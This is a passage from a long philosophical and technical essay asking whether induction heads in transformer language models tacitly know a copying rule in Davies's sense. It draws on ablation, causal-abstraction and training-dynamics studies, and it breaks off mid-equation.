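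The same issue arises at the output. GPT-2 uses the same vectors to embed tokens and to compute the final logits. To promote *anvil*, the head therefore adds something that resembles the vector for *anvil*, and one transformation can do this for every token. Some other models use separate vectors for the logits. In those models, the head copies *anvil* only if what it writes aligns with the output vector for *anvil*, and training might have to produce this alignment separately for each token. The best theory of such a circuit could have one general rule for matching but a separate copying axiom for each of 50,257 tokens.

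Matching and copying also use different weights in GPT-2, so even if both are fully general, a theory with two axioms fits the circuit better than a theory with one. The first axiom is that, for any *x*, if the current token is *x*, the model marks each position just after an earlier *x*. The second is that, for any *y* at a marked position, the model promotes *y*. The prediction for every pair of tokens *x* and *y* depends on both axioms, but a change to the copying weights could make the model promote, say, the plural of *y* without affecting the matching.

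### Whether a token leaves the same mark in every context

Davies's three conditions for tacit knowledge are easier to apply to the induction head than to a whole language model. Semantic description is no obstacle if we take the contents to be about tokens. The running vector at the second "Velvet" encodes that the current token is "Velvet", and the one at "Anvil" encodes that the current token is "Anvil" and that "Velvet" came before it. Budding appeals to the conventional meanings of words here, but copying doesn't need them, since the circuit works on meaningless sequences of random tokens. She also notes that Davies does not require the common factor itself to represent anything, so the matching weights can count as the common factor even if nobody can say what each of their 64 dimensions stands for.

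Causal systematicity requires every transition of the copying pattern to go through the same mechanism. The weights make this possible, but experiments have to show whether it happens.

Davies thought neural networks would fail to meet the condition of syntactic structure. This condition requires "Velvet" to leave a mark that is the same in every context and determines how the induction head treats "Velvet". The embedding starts out as such a mark, but three things may alter it before the head reads the running vectors.

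First, a previous-token head rarely gives all of its attention to the preceding position. In the four-word example, suppose it gives 90 per cent to the preceding word and the rest to the word before that. The record at *anvil* is then 90 per cent *velvet* and 10 per cent *salt*, and its score falls from 4 to 3.6. The record at *pepper* is now 10 per cent *velvet*, so it scores 0.4. The induction head's attention to *anvil* falls only from 93 to 89 per cent.

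Second, GPT-2 rescales each running vector to a standard size before a head reads it. If earlier layers have added a great deal to the vector at some position, the record of *velvet* makes up a smaller share of it. The record's length after rescaling therefore varies with the context, though its direction stays the same.

The third alteration is less regular. In a model with many layers, the previous-token head may come after several earlier layers, and it copies some of what they have written along with the token's identity. The record of "Velvet" in a story about a boat might then differ from its record in an article about curtains. An MLP could even cancel part of the original embedding.

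So the whole vector and the record both vary with context. The occurrences can still share a direction in the space that the induction head reads, with enough strength to stand out from everything else. This shared direction is a physical property that engages the matching weights, and it satisfies Davies's condition as worn coins of slightly different diameters do. The condition could still fail for particular tokens if their records are too weak or too similar to those of other tokens.

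### A search routine is common to every entry

Schröder complained that Davies's criterion puts networks in the same class as look-up tables. The opposite complaint is that even a look-up table can meet the criterion. For example, a machine could store 2.5 billion entries and use one routine to search them. The routine helps to cause every output, so it looks like a causal common factor for the whole copying pattern. If it is one, the machine tacitly knows the copying rule by Davies's criterion.

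Budding proposes using interventions to distinguish a common factor from memorised pairs, since changing a common factor should change every output of the relevant type. But breaking the search routine would also change every output, so we have to consider what the routine explains. It explains why the machine returns the stored answer for *velvet* and *anvil*, but the entry explains why that answer is *anvil* and not *salt*. The routine would work as before if someone filled the table with random answers. Davies excluded the nutrient supply from tacit knowledge for much the same reason.

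*Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* (Shea, 2023) makes this reply more precise by distinguishing computational steps that are content-specific from those that aren't. A step is content-specific if it gets things right only because of the particular contents at its input and output. A system that moves directly from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks" takes such a step, and its success with dogs doesn't show what it should conclude about parrots. The inference from "All sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" to "Abe flies" isn't content-specific, because it would work just as well for robins.

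Shea applies the distinction at the level of patterns of activity across a layer. At a lower level, every network multiplies and adds in the same way whatever the input, and below that every computer obeys the same physics. These common principles don't show that a network has learned anything general. The search routine doesn't show it either, because although the routine is general, each step from a pair of tokens to an answer is right only because of what is in one entry.

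The head with two points per token is similar. It multiplies points in the same way for every token, but it gets *velvet* right only because of where the two points for *velvet* happen to be. By contrast, a head that compares each point with itself gets every token right for one shared reason. Shea's distinction therefore coincides with the choice between the combining theory and the one-rule theory, at least for matching.

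Shea's distinction can't replace Davies's criterion, though. Shea suggests that a rule is a procedure that treats its inputs the same way whatever their values, and that an association is a content-specific transition. By that definition, Syst's 15 letter-sound rules are associations, since knowing the right sound for *b* doesn't help determine the right sound for *t*. Davies counts them as rules because each one covers 25 strings. Someone can tacitly know a content-specific rule, and if the combining theory applied to a model, the model would tacitly know a great many of them.

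Induction heads closely resemble some of Shea's examples of general computation. One kind of program learns to play video games using a memory of each game state and the reward that followed. It compares a new state with the stored ones and averages their rewards, giving more weight to the most similar. An induction head works in much the same way, with the text as its memory. Shea points out that such programs don't need variables, in the sense of symbols with no fixed content, because they compare particular memories. Likewise, although the one-rule theory contains an *x* and a *y*, nothing in the copying circuit has to stand for "any token".

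Shea described GPT-3 as handling long texts through trained dispositions that effectively dedicate machinery to a very large number of possible inputs. This would be a severe limitation, since there are about 127 trillion sequences of just three GPT-2 tokens. The copying circuit avoids it by using the same weights for any earlier pair of tokens. Shea did allow that some parts of transformers perform relatively general operations, such as attending to the object of a sentence, and the copying circuit is a much clearer example.

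However, the reliability of copying depends partly on content. The inference about Abe can't lead from truths to a falsehood, but a prediction that text will repeat itself can easily be wrong. The prediction is more reliable for "Velvet", which will probably precede "Anvil" again, than for "the", which precedes thousands of different nouns. The circuit treats both tokens in the same way, but a trained head might do better by matching some tokens more strongly than others. The one-rule theory would then be only approximately right about that head.

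### Whether a spare heart is a theory of hearts

A system might have the right internal structure and still not know a rule. Philosophers have debated this possibility when asking how people predict one another's behaviour. According to the "theory theory", people tacitly know a theory of how beliefs and desires lead to action. According to the simulation view, they imagine being in the other person's position, let their own decision-making run on pretend beliefs and desires, and attribute the result to the other person. Alvin Goldman, who defends simulation, argued that this takes no theory, since the simulator's mind only has to work like the other person's. Simulating a suspension bridge, by contrast, requires knowing how bridges work.

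In *The Mental Simulation Debate*, Davies (1994) saw that his own account of tacit knowledge could make the theory and simulation views indistinguishable. Wherever two proofs in a psychological theory share an axiom, the corresponding simulations might share a mental mechanism. The simulator would then satisfy the mirror constraint and so tacitly know the theory.

Davies answered that it depends on what the simulator's states are about. If I imagine "I believe that it is raining", my state is about a belief, and a mechanism that operates on such states might embody a theory of beliefs. If I simply imagine that it is raining, my state is about the weather. A mechanism that takes me from that state to a pretend decision doesn't embody a theory of beliefs, even if it has the right structure.

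Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, was not persuaded. However the simulation proceeds, it begins with a thought about what someone else believes and ends with a prediction about that person. Heal illustrated the difficulty by imagining that I could predict other people's heart rates by unknowingly running experiments on a spare heart inside me. I learn that someone has climbed three flights of stairs, and the answer "120 beats a minute" comes to mind. The heart's size, layout and muscle strength each affect a whole class of my predictions, just as the axioms of a theory of hearts would. So on Davies's account, I have a tacit theory of hearts merely because I have a heart I can consult.

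Davies and Stone, in *Mental Simulation, Tacit Theory, and the Threat of Collapse*, defended the distinction between theory and simulation. Robins, in *Mindreading and Tacit Knowledge*, replied that the distinction fails for every version of simulation, because a simulation can explain how we understand others only if it ends by attributing mental states to them. *Simulation, collapse and humean motivation* (2003) finds little danger of collapse for simulations of reasoning about what is true, but much more for simulations of reasoning about what to do, if such reasoning is Humean, which roughly means that people need desires to move them to act.

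Heal's example shows that Davies's criterion doesn't distinguish a theory of something from a working specimen of it. But the criterion does exclude a memorised list. If I had memorised a separate heart rate for every number of stairs, no single feature inside me would explain a whole class of predictions. So we can still use the criterion to decide between the four theories of copying, even if a system can meet it with less than we would normally call knowledge.

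Heal mentions two ways the spare heart differs from ordinary tacit knowledge. The theory it embodies seems guaranteed to be true, as long as other hearts are similar, and it makes no sense to say that I have forgotten part of it. On both points the copying circuit is more like ordinary tacit knowledge. Its predictions are often false, and damage to its weights could leave it able to copy some tokens but not others.

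### Passing a token along

There is a simpler reason to doubt that the circuit knows a rule. A photocopier reproduces any page through a single mechanism, and a wire carries any signal from one end to the other, so each has a common cause for everything it copies. Yet it would be odd to say that a wire tacitly knows the rule that what goes in must come out. The wire seems only to instantiate the rule, meaning that the rule is true of it.

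On its own, the copying matrix works much like a wire. Given "Anvil" at the attended position, it passes "Anvil" on. If the circuit did nothing else, it would satisfy the mirror constraint too easily for that to matter.

Davies points out that a signal at one end of a wire has the same content at the other end, if it has any content at all. Heal objects to his use of this point, but it helps here because the content does change between the copying circuit's input and its output. At the input, the running vectors register that "Anvil" came after "Velvet" earlier in the text. At the output, the raised logit makes "Anvil" more likely as the next token. The output can be mistaken even when the input is accurate, as when the story goes on to mention a velvet curtain. The circuit makes a transition from what has happened to what will happen, and a rule can describe that transition correctly or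 incorrectly. The matching weights are essential to the transition because they select which earlier token bears on the prediction.

The same point limits what the circuit could tacitly know. The copying rule mentions only tokens and their order, which are what the circuit's states register. A generalization that writers who have named a boat tend to use the name again would also predict much of the copying in the story of the *Velvet Anvil*. But the circuit needs no state that registers writers, boats or names, and it copies just as readily when there aren't any.

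Whether this counts as knowledge depends partly on what the word means. *Does the Eye Know Calculus?* compares a cook's knowledge of explicit rules with a computer's, and suggests that the two may have little in common except the name. That suspicion is stronger when the computer doesn't store the rule as a statement. A cook who knows a recipe can teach it, criticise it or decide to leave out the salt. The copying circuit's weights contribute to next-token predictions, but nothing in the circuit allows the model to consider the rule and decide against it. But Evans said much the same about a speaker's tacit knowledge of what a name refers to, which is why he did not call it belief.

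## Testing for a common cause by intervention

Counting weights shows that the copying circuit has no room for a separate entry for every pair of tokens. It doesn't show whether the circuit applies one test of sameness to all tokens or relies on agreements stored token by token in the embeddings. It also doesn't show how much a whole model relies on the circuit, because many other parts of a large model might produce the same predictions.

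Evans and Davies looked for this sort of evidence in loss, revision and acquisition, and experimenters can study all three in a network. They can remove a head, retrain the model on altered text, watch the circuit form, or give the model a token it has never met. The results should depend on how the model stores its ability to copy:

| Experiment | Separate entry for every pair | Separate matching entry for every token | One test of sameness |
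|---|---|---|---|
| Damage some of the weights | Some pairs fail and the rest survive intact | All pairs that begin with certain tokens fail | Every pair weakens |
| Retrain on a few altered pairs | Only those pairs change | Other pairs that begin with the same tokens change too | Pairs of other tokens change too |
| Add a token with a distinct vector | No copying before further training | No copying before further training | Copying at once |

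Partly damaging the mechanism would help separate these possibilities, because a look-up table with half its entries left still gives perfect answers for half the pairs. Removing the whole mechanism would not, since even a look-up table fails completely without its search routine.

### Removing heads

Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations, each time removing one attention head from a small model. They measured how much better the model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small models without MLPs, almost all of this improvement came from induction heads. The evidence was weaker for small models with MLPs, where some of the improvement could come from MLPs and heads working together. They did not ablate their largest models.

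In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) later studied two larger models, Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304. They took the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and replaced each head's output with its average over other text. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers. In one task, the models received ten labelled examples and then had to distinguish sequences such as "X H X H" from random letters. Guessing would be about 50 per cent accurate.

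| Accuracy (per cent) | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 91.3 | 88.1 |
| Without the top 1% of induction heads | 59.7 | 73.4 |
| Without a random 1% of heads | 85.9 | 86.9 |
| Without the top 3% of induction heads | 51.5 | 72.5 |
| Without a random 3% of heads | 79.7 | 84.1 |
| Top 3% kept, but unable to follow the induction pattern | 58.7 | 61.2 |

The last row comes from an experiment that kept the heads but blocked them from attending to certain tokens that had followed a token like the current one. In Llama, this caused most of the damage that removing the heads did, and in InternLM it caused more. This is better evidence about the mechanism than ablation alone because it shows that the heads mattered because of where they attended.

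But the answer was always one of two labels, "Foo" or "Bar", so the task is weak evidence about copying in general. Learning from examples also involves more than copying. According to *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), it depends mainly on other heads, called function vector heads, which carry information about the task the examples illustrate.

A more direct test is to remove every induction head while a model predicts artificial sequences of tokens. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance, so something other than induction heads must have produced some of its correct predictions. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect on any of the three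 models.

Software mistakes can easily spoil such experiments. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared a correct ablation with one taken from existing code that looked natural but intervened at the wrong point in the layer. On a copying task that GPT-2 small performs with 99.5 per cent accuracy, the two methods' estimates of each head's importance were nearly uncorrelated, and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

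### Where the damage falls

Removing the heads that copy single tokens impairs copying more for some kinds of text than for others. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama-2-7B without these heads could no longer copy lists of random tokens but could still copy lists of English words. When asked to repeat a sentence, it tended to paraphrase, writing, for example, "comments on his lines" for "comments to his lines". Llama-3-8B with its token-copying heads removed was asked to repeat a short piece of Python code, and it wrote a different program that did the same thing.

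Feucht and colleagues attribute this uneven damage to a second set of heads that copy the meanings of whole words. If they are right, it doesn't count against a shared rule in the token-copying heads, because the second set can still copy text, but only if the text has a meaning. Random tokens are therefore a better test of the token-copying heads, and the damage to copying them was severe. But the reported accuracy is an average over prompts, so it doesn't show whether copying was damaged more for some tokens than for others.

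An intervention's average effect can hide differences between examples and between positions in the text. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that a circuit identified from one version of a task can explain another version poorly, so it groups examples by the computation they seem to involve before looking for a circuit in each group. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found that removing induction heads hurt performance more the further into a text the model had read, probably because later tokens have more earlier occurrences to match.

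No published study seems to have partly damaged the circuit and then reported the effect for thousands of different first and second tokens. The experiment would take little compute. If the damage badly impaired matching for "velvet" whatever token came after it, but did not affect matching for "salt", matching would depend on something stored for each token.

### Changing one pair

We can make the four-word circuit stop copying *anvil* after *velvet* without changing how it copies any other pair. The induction head's score can also depend on the token at the earlier position, so we only need to subtract 4 from the score when the current token is *velvet* and the earlier position holds *anvil*. The score that led to copying *anvil* then falls from 4 to 0, and every other matching pair still scores 4.

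This shows that we can add an exception to a general rule, but not that the pair had its own entry before, just as a successful edit to a fact doesn't show that the original answers had a common cause. In a real head with 64 dimensions, the edit would also change the scores of other pairs. If tokens had random directions in that space, the scores of other pairs with *velvet* first or *anvil* second would typically shift by about an eighth as much, and those of unrelated pairs by about a sixty-fourth.

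Davies's test of revision is better here because it shows how a change spreads when nobody directs it. An experimenter could briefly retrain a model on texts in which a hundred chosen tokens never have the same successor twice, and then test whether it still copies after other tokens. If copying weakened after those too, it would probably have a common cause across both groups. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, since the model might have kept a general rule and learned a hundred exceptions. Nobody appears to have tried either the edit or the retraining on a copying circuit.

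### Watching the circuit form

Changes during training provide evidence about acquisition. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads formed abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Over the same period, the gap between the models' average log-probability for the correct token at position 500 and at position 50 grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. With a gap of 0.4, a model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position.

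The new predictions included the mistakes one would expect from copying. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at completing "The Dursleys" when it had already appeared in the text. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

One would expect a list to grow gradually, with common pairs first, so the sudden change suggests that a shared part fell into place. Olsson and colleagues also tested this by intervention. They let each head mix the key at a position with the key at the position before, using one adjustable number *s* between 0 and 1:

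new *k_j* = *s* *k_j* + (1 − *s*) *k_(j−1)*.

The intervention gives the head direct access to the preceding token, without help from an earlier head. With this change, one-layer models gained most of the improvement they had lacked, and larger models gained it earlier in training.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied a two-layer model without MLPs. Each sequence showed two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The model had to give that character's label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the model couldn't learn a fixed label for any character.

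After training on 50 characters and 5 labels, the model was right 99.99 per cent of the time, and it also did very well on 100 characters it had never seen. A separate, fixed network turned the pictures into vectors, so training could not adjust those vectors to make each character match itself. The matching had to depend on weights that all the characters shared. This is the clearest evidence so far of a general test of sameness, though the model was very small. The experiment tested copying less stringently, because every label had appeared in training and only some combinations of labels were new.

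Singh and colleagues also used a method they call clamping, in which they held parts of the computation in their correct form throughout training to see how fast the model learned the rest. They identified three parts: recording the preceding item, matching, and copying. The model learned each part fairly smoothly when the other two were already in place. When it had to learn all three together, there was a long plateau and then a sudden improvement, because each part is of little use without the others. An abrupt change therefore doesn't require a single indivisible cause.

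Adding characters slowed the learning of matching but not of copying, while adding labels slowed the learning of copying but not of matching. This supports a theory with one axiom for matching and another for copying over a theory with a single axiom for both.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* comes even closer to counting the causes. It uses 19 numbers to describe how a small two-layer model trains, and three of them together form the induction head. When the researchers let only those three change, the head still formed, slightly faster than when all 19 could change, and three numbers are too few to hold a separate entry for every item in the task.

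For models trained on ordinary text, the best evidence comes from Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained a billion-parameter model but ignored its errors wherever the correct token completed a pair that had already appeared in the text. This removed most of the training signal for copying. After 5,000 training steps, the model continued repeated sequences of random tokens correctly 13.3 per cent of the time, compared with 93.7 per cent for an ordinary model. A control model, trained with errors ignored at the same number of randomly chosen positions, scored 93.5 per cent.

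Most of the random pairs in the test would rarely if ever occur in ordinary text. The ordinary model must have learned to copy them by copying other pairs, much as a learner who hears five strings read aloud may be able to read 120 more. But nearly every token would have appeared in some repeated pair, so the model could still have a separate matching entry for each token. To test for this, researchers could ignore errors during training only for repeated pairs that begin with certain tokens, then check whether the model copies after those tokens anyway. No one seems to have tried this version of the experiment.

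### Giving the model a new token

*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) proves that training doesn't always produce a general copying rule. The proof concerns a model with one attention layer that has to output the single token it receives. As the embedding dimension grows while the number of training tokens stays fixed, early training stops improving the model's ability to copy tokens it has never seen.

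The copying weights are roughly the sum of *x x*ᵀ over the training tokens, where *x* is a token's vector. The copying strength of a new token with vector *u* is therefore roughly the sum of (*x · u*)², which measures how much *u* overlaps with the training vectors. With *n* training tokens and random vectors of length 1 in *d* dimensions, this sum averages *n*/*d*. A token from the training data gets 1 from its own contribution and about (*n* − 1)/*d* from the rest.

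| Training tokens | Dimensions | Strength for a new token | Strength for a training token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 768 | 0.13 | 1.13 |
| 50,257 | 768 | 65.4 | 66.4 |

With 100 tokens, copying is mostly token by token, because a token's own contribution makes up almost 90 per cent of its copying strength. With a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's, that share is only 1.5 per cent, and the sum is close to a multiple of the identity matrix. This gives one way to measure how nearly a network knows a general rule, and Davies needed such a measure for his answer to Schröder. The calculation is idealised, because common tokens contribute more than rare ones in real training, and one head has only 64 dimensions.

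Boix-Adserà and colleagues also found a remedy, which was to replace a head's W_OV with W_OV + *b*I, where I is the identity matrix and *b* is one adjustable number. Training could then improve the copying of unseen tokens as well as seen ones, because *b* affects all tokens equally. This makes *b* the causal common factor in the modified head.

Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, tested how ten-layer models trained on logic problems handled new tokens. Given "If A then B" and "A", for example, a model had to derive "B" and write out its reasoning, which meant repeating symbols from the problem. The models did well with familiar symbols, but standard ones failed on tokens that had never appeared in training.

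They failed partly because training had taught them never to output those tokens. The new tokens' vectors had also become nearly identical. Training normally includes a small pull on every weight towards zero. Familiar tokens' vectors stay apart because the model has to tell them apart, but nothing keeps the vectors of unused tokens apart, so the differences between them shrink. Google's Gemma 3 models have 99 unused tokens, and in the smallest of these models the average cosine similarity between their vectors is 0.78, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens. (A value of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.)

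Failure with such tokens is weak evidence against a general rule, because a model may have learned the rule but be unable to tell the tokens apart. Lazić and colleagues kept all the embeddings at their random starting values so that new tokens stayed distinct, and models could then handle unseen symbols. Training could not store agreements in those fixed embeddings, so the ability had to come from weights shared by all the tokens. But it may not have come from induction heads, since the problems require more than copying.

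A simple experiment would settle the question for an ordinary language model. Researchers could give GPT-2 a new token with a random vector of typical length, put the token in a text twice, and see whether the induction heads copy what followed its first occurrence. A second new token could follow the first, to test copying as well as matching. No published study seems to have reported this experiment.

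### Swapping a state between two texts

Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues set out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), is a formal relative of the mirror constraint. It compares a network with a simpler, high-level account of what the network computes. An alignment pairs each variable in the account with part of the network's internal state. Researchers test the alignment with an interchange intervention. They run the network on one input while replacing that part with its value from another input, make the same change in the high-level account, and check whether the two outputs agree.

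For example, the four-word circuit predicts *anvil* for the text "salt velvet anvil pepper velvet" and *pepper* for "anvil salt pepper velvet salt". A high-level account of copying might have a variable for the word to look for, which is *velvet* in the first text and *salt* in the second. Suppose we align this variable with the induction head's query at the last position.

We now run the circuit on the first text but insert the query from the second. The account predicts that the circuit will find *salt* in the first text and promote the word that followed it there, *velvet*. The new query scores 4 at the second position, which holds *velvet* and has *salt* as its record, and 0 everywhere else. The second position therefore gets 93 per cent of the attention, and the circuit predicts *velvet* with a probability of 97 per cent.

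*Velvet* was not the original prediction for either text. A machine with a separate entry for every pair would have used its entry for *salt* and *pepper* on the second text, and copying that active entry into its run on the first text would make it predict *pepper*. The swap therefore shows that the query determines which word the circuit looks for and doesn't contain the prediction itself.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the two outputs agree, and it measures how nearly an account is right. A related method, causal scrubbing, replaces internal states with states from other texts that should make no difference if the account is correct. The post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies it to a two-layer model without MLPs. According to the notes *Causal Scrubbing, 2022*, a simple account of the induction heads preserved only 35 per cent of the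 model's performance. A revised account preserved 86 per cent, partly by allowing the heads to compare three consecutive tokens instead of one. The rule about A and B therefore seems to describe only roughly what these heads do on ordinary text.

A head can pass tests of this kind without meeting the mirror constraint. A swap changes the value of a state, such as which word to look for, but not the mechanism that uses the value. The head that stores two separate points for every token would pass the same swaps as the head that compares each point with itself. To tell them apart, we have to change a mechanism, by adding a token or moving an embedding. *Causal Abstraction* covers changes to both values and mechanisms, so the theory allows for the missing tests.

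### Does Quine's challenge return?

More than one account may pass all the tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple Boolean functions, which turn true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output. The networks were small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also pass the causal tests for one network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

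This is worrying, but rivals are easy to find in such small tasks. A Boolean function with two inputs has only four cases, which allows 16 combinations of a case to run and a case to take a state from. With four words and five positions there are 1,024 texts, and more than a million combinations. More swaps can rule out more rivals, but may still leave more than one. Some of the rivals may also be compatible. In the model that Singh and colleagues studied, the strongest induction head could solve about 98 per cent of problems alone, and the other induction heads could do the same without it, so the model contains two circuits that are each enough for the task.

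Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raised a more serious difficulty in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Most researchers assume that an alignment is linear, meaning that each variable corresponds to certain directions in the network's internal vectors, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a limit, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm.

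An alignment with no limit on its complexity could make the match trivial. Suppose a network's internal state is different for every text. The alignment could then include a table that assigns to each state whatever value the algorithm needs, and the match we credited to the network would come from the table. Even the copying model with 2.5 billion entries might count as following a single general rule.

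Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) used similar reasoning against simple theories of what it takes for a physical object to run a program. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) points out that their arguments treated each state of the system as an undivided whole and put few limits on how states could match the program. David Chalmers replied by dividing the program's states into components and requiring a physical counterpart for each.

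Requiring a linear alignment helps but isn't enough. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear alignments can link causally unrelated features so that they imitate the variable the researchers were looking for. In one experiment, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. More restricted alignments avoid some of these errors but fail on tasks that need more flexible ones.

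A better reply for the copying circuit is that researchers don't have to search for an alignment, because the head's weights determine what it reads. Two running vectors count as the same for matching if W_Q maps them to the same query or W_K maps them to the same key. This is close to Davies's condition of syntactic structure. An alignment that depends on a hidden table would not meet that condition, because nothing in the head uses the table. When researchers do have to fit an alignment, they can at least test it on tokens they left out of the fitting.

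If alignments were unrestricted, every experiment would fit both the list and the general rule, and Quine's challenge would return in full. When the alignment is tied to the head's weights, the two theories make different predictions about the swapped query. A theory with separate matching entries and a theory with one test of sameness also predict different results for a new token. Nobody has checked the new-token prediction in an ordinary language model, but an experiment could settle it.

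Quine's example of dividing ABC into AB and C, or into A and BC, has a close counterpart inside the head. The head's score is *q · k*. For any invertible matrix R, replacing every key with R*k* and every query with (Rᵀ)⁻¹*q* leaves all the scores unchanged. We could describe a query by its original 64 numbers or by the 64 new ones, and both descriptions would account for matching equally well. But none of the theories of copying includes a claim about what any one of those numbers stands for, so the choice of description doesn't affect which theory is true.

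## One mechanism or several

The four-word circuit contains one induction head, so it is easy to say what its predictions have in common. Trained models contain many induction heads and other components that can produce the same predictions. Davies's criterion requires a causal common factor, and it isn't obvious how to apply it when several components could qualify.

### Heads that share the work and heads that divide it

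Two made-up models, each with two induction heads, show that the number of heads matters less than what each head covers. The table lists how much each head adds to the logit of the correct next word.

| Current word | Sharing model, head 1 | Sharing model, head 2 | Dividing model, head 1 | Dividing model, head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *velvet* | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| *anvil* | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| *salt* | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
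| *pepper* | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

Both models give the correct word a logit of 5, or a probability of 98 per cent if the other three words have logits of 0. Removing head 1 lowers the sharing model's probability to 71 per cent, whatever the current word is. In the dividing model, removing it prevents copying after *velvet* or *anvil* but doesn't affect copying after *salt* or *pepper*.

The sharing model satisfies the mirror constraint for the copying rule. Both of its heads help to cause every transition, so both are common factors, and Davies's wording doesn't rule out having more than one. The dividing model doesn't satisfy the constraint, because neither of its heads helps to cause all the transitions. At most, it has tacit knowledge of two narrower rules, one for each half of its vocabulary.

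The small model that Singh and colleagues trained looks like a case of sharing. Its strongest induction head can do nearly all the task alone, so it must handle nearly all the characters. Several other heads also do well by themselves. Removing just one head would have hidden this, and the researchers warn that such experiments can make a working component look useless.

GPT-2 small has two induction heads in one layer that seem redundant but may not be. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that one specialises in longer matches, such as completing "A B C … A B" with C, while the other mostly handles single-token matches. The evidence is an inspection of the ten main features associated with each head. If the report is right, the short-match head could still be a common cause of all copying, with the long-match head adding a second cause where more of the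 text repeats. The division depends on match length, not on which tokens are involved, so it doesn't support a theory with separate axioms for *velvet* and *salt*.

Nearly every head apparently copies a little, including heads that fail the usual tests, although few are induction heads. According to *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), Bansal and colleagues found in 2023 that removing heads in order, starting with the weakest copiers, reduced a model's total copying capacity almost linearly from the beginning.

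### Heads that take over when others fail

GPT-2 small can complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this ability to 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from "John", and three "name movers" copy the remaining name. When the researchers removed all three name movers, the gap between the logits of "Mary" and "John" shrank by only 5 per cent, because eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over.

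The fact that a backup can take over when the name movers are disabled doesn't show that they were inactive before. The mains supply lights a hospital ward even if a generator would start immediately if the mains failed. The mirror constraint concerns what causes the transitions in the working system, so a spare mechanism isn't evidence against a common cause.

The backup heads weaken the evidence from loss that Evans recommended. Before the damage, four of the eight behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, one mainly copied "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. A damaged model that relies on such a mixed group could fail on some cases but not others, as a list would, even if the intact model used one general mechanism.

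Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them, had led GPT-2 to develop backups. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. When they removed one attention layer, a later one often promoted the original answer more strongly. Some late MLPs, which normally suppress the leading answer, also suppressed it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost support for the answer.

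McGrath and colleagues ask whether the component responsible for an answer is the one that produces it in the intact model or one that compensates when the first is removed. For the mirror constraint, it is the former. They also describe how to isolate that component's direct effect, without any compensation, by changing it while holding all the others at their original values. This method suits heads that write the answer themselves, but it would miss a previous-token head, which influences the answer only through an induction head.

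Compensation is also irregular, and not all of it comes from backup components. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads from models running on ordinary text. The repair was usually partial, varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes more than made up for the loss. They estimate that perhaps 30 per cent of it came from the step that rescales the running vector. Removing a head tends to shorten the vector, and rescaling then amplifies what remains without any other component taking over.

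### Are the backups idle beforehand?

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, look for backups by measuring how much more each head matters after the main heads are removed. In their version of the Mary and John task, removing the name movers reduced the gap between the logits from 2.57 to 2.29, while the known backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backups at their original outputs, the gap shrank by a further 0.57, so the rise had offset part of the loss. The backups as a group were already active in the intact model, where they contributed 0.57.

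Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some later components constantly oppose part of what an earlier one contributes. In their view, removing the earlier component also removes this opposition, which looks like repair even though nothing has switched on.

They tested the idea mainly on models that judge statements true or false. Instead of deleting an important neuron, they varied its signal by degrees, from its normal value (a dose of 1), through a neutral midpoint (0), to the value it would have for the opposite answer (−1). A later component's contribution to the answer roughly followed a straight line,

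contribution = *own* + *γ* × dose,

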